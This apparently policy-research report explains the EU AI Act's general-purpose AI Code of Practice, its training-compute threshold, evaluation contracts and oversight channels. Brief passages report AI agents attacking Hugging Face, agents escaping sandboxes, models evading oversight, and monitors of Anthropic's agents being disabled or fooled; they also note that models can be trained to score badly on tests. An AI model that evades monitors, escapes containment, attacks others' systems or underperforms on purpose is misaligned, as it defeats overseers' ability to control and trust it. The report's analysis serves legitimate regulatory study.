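Bengio and Anderljung had both co-written *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which argued that outsiders as well as developers should test models for dangerous capabilities. By the third draft, researchers were asking how deep that testing should go. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers may miss risks inside the model, and described how evaluators could study the model remotely without exposing the company's secrets.

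The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, but did not define "sufficient". The third draft also required outside assessment, and industry bodies attacked it as "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that mandatory outside evaluation would go beyond the law because the Act's preamble allows companies to test models internally or externally. It added that qualified evaluators were scarce and that nobody had yet established how to judge the quality of their tests. The think tank interface accepted that the field was young but proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a company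 had searched for four weeks without finding anyone qualified. It argued that guaranteed demand would encourage new evaluators to enter the market.

The final Code is close to interface's position. Outside evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk unless one of two exemptions applies:

- The model is at least as safe as an earlier one, which among other things means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences.
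- The company could not find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, which is four weeks.

The first exemption should rarely help a company that is releasing its most capable model yet. The second could let a company that sets unattractive terms avoid the evaluation, but the company then has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

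The Code also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It provides for access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The words "where appropriate" leave companies some room to refuse this kind of access, which the industry paper had asked the drafters not to emphasise.

The rules on testing after release may help more researchers. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. In the first draft, access and protection from retaliation were optional.

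The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It does not specify whether testing fees create such dependence. A single contract probably does not, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the definition.

### What signing means, and who has signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Samwald and colleagues wrote into it that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

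Signing the code may also matter in the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing. In the chapter's first recital, the signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. A voluntary code cannot extend the Act, but OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that they had no such responsibility during testing.

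The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code:

| Position | Companies and organisations |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
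| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Major developers not on the list | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba |

An earlier version of the list had 28 full signatories. Eight of them, none a leading developer, no longer appear on it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. These changes hardly affect the safety chapter, which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The chairs assumed while drafting that there would be five to 15 such providers, so Meta's absence alone leaves a larger gap than the loss of all eight.

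The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessment. The Taskforce could become influential because the Code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and companies can use the meetings to discuss with the regulator what these words mean in practice. Outside researchers presumably have no seat, so they would have to send their evidence to the AI Office or a signatory.

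### Disputes over the drafts

Campaigners accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies, while the companies still found the text too restrictive, according to ActuIA's *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI*. The industry paper offers a way to check the first claim, because its requests can be compared with the final text:

| Request | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Refused, though the Code has two exemptions |
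| Take harmful manipulation off the main list of risks | Refused |
| Drop the required qualifications for companies' own evaluation teams | Partly granted: the listed qualifications are now only indicative |
| Stop requiring reports of near misses | Partly granted: a near miss needs no incident report of its own, but can oblige a company to update its risk assessment |
| Test only in languages the company claims to support | The Code no longer mentions testing in particular languages |
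| Drop a separate assessment of each model's risks four weeks after notification | Granted |

Industry therefore did not get the two changes that would have altered the chapter most, but it got more of what it wanted on the details. The comparison cannot show why the drafters made each change, since others may have asked for the same things. The change on languages is a loss for Europe, because the first draft had suggested multilingual tests that reflect the continent's diversity.

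Civil society groups also complained of unequal access to the drafters. They shared working-group meetings with hundreds of other participants, while developers had their own workshops. The chairs had good reason to hold some separate meetings with developers, because they needed to know what companies could carry out and how long their tests took, but that does not explain why groups representing affected people had no equivalent from the start. The chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions only after the third draft, by which time they had settled much of the Code's structure.

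#### Which risks come first

The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside loss of control and cyberattacks. By the third draft it was no longer on the main list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and that its preamble mentions both discrimination and harm to privacy. CDT's European deputy director now co-chairs the Advisory Forum. Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), also criticised the choice of risks and worried about the effect on smaller developers.

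The drafters relied on another part of the Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Only a very capable model is likely to help someone build a biological weapon, whereas much simpler software can discriminate. This is a reasonable basis for a list of frontier risks, but it does not fully answer CDT, because an advanced model can discriminate in ways that simpler software cannot.

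The final Code lists non-discrimination and privacy among the examples that companies must consider when they look for risks beyond the four it specifies. A company can then conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, which it cannot do for the four specified risks. Researchers who study discrimination would therefore provide the most useful evidence by showing that a harmful effect appears or grows as models become more capable.

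In a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs described "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not say which provisions they would have written differently. They also called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They were judging their own work, but few governments had anything as detailed at the time.

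### Whether companies follow the chapter

Outsiders can check compliance only in part, because companies send their full safety reports to the AI Office. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies, and that the number had more than doubled during 2025. The Code may have contributed to the increase, as may earlier voluntary promises and California's new law. A published framework does not prove that a company follows it.

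Some evaluators already use the chapter as a standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies' external testing with the Code's requirements, including four companies that have not signed the Code (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). METR based an example framework for developers mainly on the chapter.

OpenAI, a signatory, failed to file a required report after its models interacted with RubyGems in May 2026. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. One missing report shows that the AI Office can't rely on companies alone to learn of incidents, though not that OpenAI ignores the rest of the chapter. In August the office asked the largest developers about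 their monitoring and outside testing.

The July attack on Hugging Face also exposed a gap in the Code. The Code's measures include treating a model as a possible insider threat and keeping it in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, but their stated aim is to stop the model from copying its own weights out of the company. The Code has no equally specific measure to stop agents from attacking someone else's computers, although companies should consider such attacks when they assess loss of control and cyber risk. Researchers who know which sandboxes failed, and why, could help write such a measure.

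Checking all this takes skilled staff. In July 2025, the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they recommended headhunting and offering higher pay, as the UK institute does. A year later, the office's safety team had 38 people.

### Why the Code could carry so much detail

Lawmakers had left the choice of tests to a later text, so the drafters could specify access to a model's activations or the length of an evaluation without renegotiating the law.

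The independent experts also wrote the text themselves, so people who had worked on evaluations chose the words. When a researcher advises an official instead, an important qualification can be lost over several rounds of editing by people who may not know why it is there. The chairs took comments but did not need the kind of consensus that has slowed the standards committee.

The deadline also gave developers who disliked a measure more reason to negotiate over its wording than to delay the whole Code. Their duties under the Act would start on schedule with or without a Code, and the Act allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if the Code was not ready by then.

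This arrangement gave a great deal of influence to the AI Office and the few chairs it selected. Different chairs might well have kept discrimination on the main list or dropped loss of control from it. A researcher is therefore likely to achieve more by applying to draft such a text than by commenting on it later.

New research can still affect companies without a new version of the Code. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond common practice. If someone publishes a much better test, a company may have to update its risk assessment. Signatories must also consider relevant information from the Scientific Panel when they identify risks, so the panel can influence their work without sending an alert.

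The commitments themselves can change only when the Code is revised. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. If the Commission keeps to that interval, the first review will be in mid-2027. A researcher who wants to change the text could start now by choosing one measure, drafting replacement wording and collecting evidence to support it.

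## The training-compute threshold: a technical measure written into law

The Code's safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. That classification depends largely on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations used to train a model. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Researchers had found that training compute roughly predicts how capable a model will be, and lawmakers turned that finding into a legal test at the end of 2023. The test is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

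### What researchers knew about compute

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers track the models' progress by measuring the error in these predictions. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws, which describe how this error falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces data on 231 language models that show the same trend.

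Regulators need to know what a model can do, but compute is less closely linked to that. Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict its performance on any one of them. Compute therefore gives little information to someone worried about biological weapons, who needs to know how a model performs on a narrow set of tasks.

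The Act sets a higher standard in *Recital 111*, under which thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Compute predicts general capability reasonably well, but it is much harder to defend as a predictor of risk because, according to Erben and colleagues, even the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood.

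### How the number got into the Act

The European Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, wanted stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, the term then used for the most capable general-purpose models. Germany, France and Italy refused, and the talks reached deadlock on 10 November 2023, according to Bareis (2023). The dispute threatened the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* explains that the French and German representatives did not want these models regulated at all because they feared a competitive disadvantage for their own companies.

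The negotiators needed a threshold that would apply to a few leading developers and exempt the rest. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) described a compromise with two thresholds, one for training compute and one for the number of business users. By 7 December, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), only compute triggered automatic classification, and the number of business users had become one of several criteria for designating models case by case.

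Two days later, the law professor Hacker (2023) objected that the 10^25 threshold was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Covering so few models was probably part of the threshold's appeal to governments that wanted to protect their own developers. It was still only a tenth of the reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked.

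Compute also had practical advantages. It is a single number, and companies have to plan for it before they start training. Outsiders can check it against records of chip use without seeing how the model works. More compute costs more money, so the threshold was supposed to place the burden on the richest companies. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million, which many companies can afford.

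### Calculating a model's compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the operations needed to train a model on each token. Predicting the token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Over 10^25? |
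|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 400 billion, of which 40 billion are active for each token | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The third model is the same size as the second but is trained on more data. The fourth is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count toward its training compute. It has as many parameters as the first model but uses a tenth of the compute.

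The formula is accurate enough for most purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25, and Erben and colleagues got 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 18 days. Leading companies' training runs usually last two to four months.

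The two methods typically differ by a factor of about 1.4, and sometimes by a factor of two. This doesn't matter for a model far above the threshold, but whether a model close to it has crossed could be disputed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have crossed the threshold.

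### What a provider has to count

Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the training-compute total. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to write all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible.

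Providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. They can also leave out the training of a parent model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

Erben and colleagues' expert group advised the Commission while it wrote these rules, and the two texts agree on much of this, including how to treat failed experiments. They differ on synthetic data, where Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate any data that other developers could reuse, because it is so hard to trace. They also wanted providers to report both a hardware estimate and a formula estimate so that officials could compare them. The Commission lets providers choose one method, which is simpler for companies but removes an easy way to spot under-reporting.

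### Notification, objections and designation

The provider has to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is over 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period starts then, and the notification must include the estimate and the method used to calculate it. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before its release. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, because any later training it does adds to the total.

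With the notification, the provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is not finished. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers that a well-protected model still poses risks that its provider has to manage. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. They end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

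This argument gets easier to make every year for a model of a given size, because the definition refers to the most advanced models. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Even the lower rate means 64-fold growth in three years, so a model slightly over 10^25 would soon fall far behind the leaders. The Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

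Lawyers also disagree about what the provider has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. If so, a provider could concede that its model is among the best in the world and still contest the classification. The Commission does not rule out this argument, but it refuses to consider safeguards, which would be the most obvious evidence for it.

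The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* says that only one criterion is connected to compute, but the formula for compute multiplies the number of parameters by the dataset size. Only the later criteria, such as benchmark results and the number of users, add independent information.

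ESM3, the protein-design model discussed earlier under alerts, shows why criteria other than training compute are needed. Qureshi and colleagues estimate that its training used only a tenth of the threshold, so their case for designation relies partly on its state-of-the-art performance in protein design.

### Four technical objections

As training methods improve, companies need less compute to reach the same capability. Erben and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that once required a model with about 34 billion parameters for strong performance. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models over time.

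Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold should identify frontier models, not every model with a given capability. Companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models, so the most advanced ones still take the most compute to train. This is a good answer if the aim is early warning of new capabilities, but it is less convincing for a specific danger. A model that can guide a novice through growing a virus stays just as dangerous when a larger one appears, unless society has improved its defences.

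Suppose a company distils the 400-billion-parameter model in the table into the 70-billion-parameter model, using the larger model to generate five trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 operations. This raises the smaller model's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the company publishes the generated data, it no longer has to count the compute used to generate them, and the total falls back below the threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model never count towards the smaller model's total.

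Erben and colleagues defend leaving out the parent model's training compute because nobody knows how to calculate what share of it a smaller model has inherited. The parent model will often be subject to the extra duties itself, but its provider's risk assessment does not necessarily cover models that another company distils from it.

A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute when answering, either by reasoning for longer or by writing many answers and picking the best. This does not change its training compute. Erben and colleagues consider the extra compute outside the scope of a threshold for developers because it is spent downstream, but they would count it when it forms part of training. In AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing itself, choosing each move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it, so leaving out that compute would make the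 training total almost meaningless.

The reply settles how to count training compute, but regulators still have to deal with models that become more capable after release. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the threshold would apply in the same way to one copy of a model as to 700.

Under the Commission's one-third rule, another company that modifies the 400-billion-parameter model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is more than the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk. AllenAI researchers used far less, about 5 × 10^20 operations, for preference training of their Tülu 405B model, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can significantly strengthen specific capabilities relevant to systemic risk.

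The rules also leave a gap just below the threshold. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is over 10^25. The second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not normally count as a provider, and the first did not do the extra training. Probably neither company has to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues had advised adding the two amounts together. The Commission replies to such cases that the one-third rule is only indicative and may change, and admits that few modifications currently meet it.

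### Raising, lowering or replacing the threshold

Hacker thought in 2023 that the threshold covered too few models, while Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that it covered too many and recommended raising it to 10^26. They forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026, with error ranges stretching from 25 models to about 2,000. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and the threshold to be reviewed twice a year. Concentrating on so few models makes sense given how small the AI Office's evaluation unit is.

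If the threshold were raised, however, providers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations would no longer have to notify the Commission or prove that their models are not among the most advanced. The Commission would have to find the dangerous exceptions itself and designate them one by one. If the main constraint is a lack of staff, the AI Office could keep the lower threshold and choose which of the notified models to examine closely.

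The Commission could change the threshold by delegated act. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change it, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25.

The Joint Research Centre has looked for ways to supplement compute. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts with the AI Office, and in October 2025 it released six of their studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues. The European Commission (2025) presented them as scientific groundwork for applying the Act, but they do not represent its position. The other five cover the following questions:

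- when a model counts as general-purpose, the subject of Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*
- when a modified model has changed its behaviour enough to count as a new one
- how to identify high-impact capabilities
- what safety benchmarks can contribute, the subject of Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*
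- whether a model's reach, meaning the number of people who use it, should count as a sign of systemic risk

A test of behaviour could identify a modification that uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous, which the one-third rule cannot do. But many small companies would have to test their models to find out whether the law applies to them. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes reach as a possible key indicator. Reach is relevant to harms such as manipulation, where damage grows with the audience. It is a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons, because a single user could cause a catastrophe, and it is unknown until after release.

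Erben and colleagues considered two other replacements. A threshold based on training cost would require rules on which salaries and experiments to include, and officials would have to adjust it as computing became cheaper. Capability benchmarks come closer to measuring what the law is about, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and a developer can train a model to score badly.

Training compute was written into law as a threshold, despite its weak link to risk, because a company can calculate it in advance and an official can check the result. Researchers who propose a better measure should therefore show that it tracks risk more closely and also say who would do the measuring, at what point in development, and how large the error would be. A list of current models that would move above or below the threshold would also help the AI Office estimate the work involved.

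### Where the Scientific Panel comes in

When a provider contests its classification, panel members could, for example, judge whether the provider's benchmark forecasts are credible or which models count as the most advanced that year. They can also advise on changing the threshold. The Commission has invited both the panel and the wider research community to contribute when it reviews its guidelines.

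The panel's second ground for a qualified alert is that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. This ground is useful when a provider has not notified the Commission. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, so a researcher can look for models that are missing. If the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, the researcher can estimate the training compute, the main evidence for an alert, with a single multiplication. The Commission can then designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify it.

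Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a closed model's training compute from its benchmark results, based on how much compute such results normally take. The estimate would be rough, and a company with unusually efficient methods would appear to be hiding compute. The panel might still have grounds for an alert, because a model that performs as well as the most advanced ones qualifies under Article 51 however little compute its developer used.

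## Evaluation contracts and public consultations

A researcher without a seat on the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum can still work for the AI Office under contract, answer its consultations or join its staff. People inside AI companies can also report to it in confidence. The Irish Times article *‘You should freak out’* reported in March 2026 that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including the evaluation organisation METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight.

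### The tender

METR's contract appears to come from a 2025 call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value of the whole tender at €9,080,000. According to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, five of its six lots each cover one type of risk. The sixth pays for software and cloud infrastructure to test AI agents. Press reports and the winners' own announcements identify contractors on four lots:

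- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, names SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors.
- Loss of control: METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI won contracts in late 2025, according to The Irish Times.
- Harmful manipulation: FAR.AI is a subcontractor for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.
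- Sociotechnical risks: Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark as collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford.

FAR.AI's work lasts three years, and Technopolis's runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. If the first lot is of average value, its six organisations get about €84,000 a year each, which is roughly enough for one researcher but little for studies that need laboratories and dozens of volunteers.

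For each risk, the contractor and the AI Office first hold workshops to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of capability should cause concern. The contractor then develops new tests that only the Commission may see, and adds existing public tests to the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure for assessing risk, briefs officials regularly on new models and incidents, and runs larger experiments on demand. These can include uplift studies, which test how much a model helps novices.

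The use of public tests lets researchers without a contract contribute. SecureBio (2026) plans to bring its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and to have human experts take such tests for comparison. A researcher with a good published benchmark could offer it to the contractor for the risk it covers.

### What a contractor gains and gives up

Contractors can build the tests that Scientific Panel members can only recommend, and repeat them on every new model. They also help set the thresholds in the workshops, when officials may not yet have a firm view.

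A contractor could examine the inside of a company's model only if the European Commission also ordered access under Article 92 and appointed the contractor as an evaluator, for example from a standing list of experts. The contractor would then need its own secure systems or the use of someone else's, which a small university group may find difficult to arrange.

In return, the contractor loses some control over its research. The AI Office chooses the experiments, and the contractor cannot publish the private tests. This secrecy is justified because a developer that had seen a test could train its model to pass it. But it also prevents other researchers from checking the tests for mistakes, and academics who work on the tests can't publish papers on them.

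Research grants leave researchers more freedom than contracts do. In 2025 the EU's Horizon Europe programme offered funding under the European Commission's call *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*. The call text, which Ideal-ist reproduces, lists support for the AI Office's evaluations among the expected outcomes. That call has closed, but a similar one in future would suit a team that wants to publish its methods.

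### When one organisation has three roles

METR tests models for developers and works for the regulator, and Hjalmar Wijk, who led one of its studies, sits on the Scientific Panel. FAR.AI leads one lot, and its co-founder Adam Gleave is also on the panel. These overlaps create conflicts of interest that the Commission has to manage, though they are not evidence of misconduct.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's close work with AI developers. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. An outsider with ordinary access could not have found these weaknesses, so the Commission has good reason to want METR's help.

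The same access makes METR dependent on the companies. A developer that disliked its findings could refuse it access next time, whether or not it had paid METR. METR may also have to withhold from the Commission what it learns inside a company, and it must keep the Commission's private tests secret from the company. A panel member could have a conflict of interest if the AI Office asked for advice on a test that the member's own organisation was being paid to build.

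Ties to campaigns matter too. SaferAI helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its enforcement powers, and its policy lead told Soares that the message was to use them "actively and early". If the Commission later used a test from SaferAI's consortium to support a fine, the fined company's lawyers would probably quote that letter.

The July rules address some of this. The Commission must consider whether it has appointed the same expert before, as well as checking the expert's contracts with providers. Evaluators have to declare their interests, as panel members do, and stay independent throughout. The Commission can dismiss an evaluator whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

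These rules do not automatically exclude anyone for a recent contract with a developer. Other EU agencies are stricter. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, points out that the European Medicines Agency does not accept experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Because so few people are qualified to evaluate AI, Uuk proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028, then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest from the previous 12 months. Uuk also wanted evaluators to wait a year before joining a provider. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

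A larger gap is that the July rules, which cover experts who evaluate a particular model for the Commission, do not cover contractors who only build tests, help to set thresholds or write briefings. Safeguards for these contractors depend on procurement law and their contracts. The Commission could publish each contractor's ties to AI companies, as it does for panel members, and bar an organisation from evaluating any model it has tested for the developer.

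The same problem may arise in a new EU evaluation body. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises a call to set one up, with operations expected to start in 2027. According to ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), the Commission wants it because most leading outside evaluators are based outside the EU. The body is meant both to support the regulator and to help providers comply with the Act. Unless it separates the two jobs, its staff could judge a company that followed their advice.

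### Following comments into the final rules

Anyone can answer a public consultation. The Commission ran one on the draft of the July rules from 12 March to 9 April 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) counted five published responses after one day, including one from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association. Later responses came from the technology industry groups CCIA Europe (2026) and BSA (2026) and the Future of Life Institute. The Actuarial Association of Europe also replied, in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026).

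Comparing the requests with the two versions of the rules shows what changed:

| Request | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe: give providers at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| CCIA Europe: hold outside experts to strict cybersecurity rules | Only general promises on security | The Act's cybersecurity duty applies to experts |
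| CCIA Europe: let providers object to an expert | No such right | Providers can send reasoned objections |
| CCIA Europe: stop the Commission from appointing panel members directly | Direct appointment allowed | Direct appointment allowed |
| AI & Partners: limit access to what the evaluation needs | A broad list of types of access | A similar list, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
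| Future of Life Institute: make experts declare their interests | No declaration | Declaration required |
| Future of Life Institute: publish summaries of evaluation results | No provision | No provision |

The cybersecurity comment is the easiest to trace. CCIA Europe complained that the draft disregarded Article 78(2) of the AI Act, which requires authorities to protect the information they receive. The final rules include a paragraph that applies that article to outside experts. Two paragraphs later, a reference to providers' objections mistakenly gives the number of the cybersecurity paragraph. The error would make sense if someone had inserted the paragraph late and forgotten to renumber the reference.

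Even this does not prove that CCIA Europe caused the change. The Commission did not explain in the regulation which comments it had accepted. A committee of national governments also gave an opinion on the text, so a government may have asked for the same change.

Still, most of the successful requests asked for a limited change to a particular article, and several pointed to a rule that the EU already applied elsewhere. The Actuarial Association of Europe kept its comments narrow because it saw little scope for changing the substance of an implementing act. Uuk asked for a formal way for researchers to submit evidence during a case. This would have created a new procedure, and the Commission did not adopt it.

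Technical detail can suit rules like these. The final rules let the Commission set a minimum speed for its access to a model, including how quickly the model responds and how much data it can process. Neither PPC Land nor Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* mentions this in its account of the draft. A slow connection can ruin a test in which an agent takes thousands of steps, which anyone who has run such a test would know but an official might not.

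The AI Office also holds smaller workshops on specific questions. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online discussion of what qualifications and independence the Code of Practice's external evaluators should have. The office wrote up the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Another Commission *Call for participants* concerned "embedded evaluations", which probably means tests by outsiders working inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic. In these workshops, unlike with written comments, officials can ask follow-up questions.

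### Working at the AI Office

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office's safety unit had more than 40 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A Commission official gave a figure of 38 in July.

The European Commission (2026) expects to fill about 40 more jobs during 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance teams. The jobs are for contract agents, who are temporary staff and normally have to be EU citizens. They include posts for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The two teams had 72 people between them in July, so they would grow by more than half if all 40 joined. Some of these jobs may be among the 38 extra posts that still depend on the 2027 budget.

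The Commission also takes national experts on secondment, normally from public bodies that keep paying their salaries. This could suit someone at a national AI safety institute who wants to return to the same job afterwards.

Unlike most outsiders, AI Office employees can see confidential files and help decide which models to examine. They cannot publish what they learn from those files, but they can still do some research. Nine AI Office employees and two from the Joint Research Centre co-wrote a paper in *Science* on how to get useful information from AI evaluations without excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). They wrote it in a personal capacity, after an AI Office workshop in April 2025.

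### The whistleblower channel

Some of the most important evidence never leaves a company. For example, an engineer may know that a developer ignored a failed safety test, or that its monitoring missed an AI agent's escape. Such people can report this through the AI Office's encrypted whistleblower tool, anonymously if they wish, and officials can use the same tool to ask them questions.

The AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees, so it could protect an outside evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement. It protects only people who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. It would be much less help to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired them for reporting. Its feedback deadlines are also meant for national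 authorities, so someone who writes to the AI Office may have no right to an answer by a particular date.

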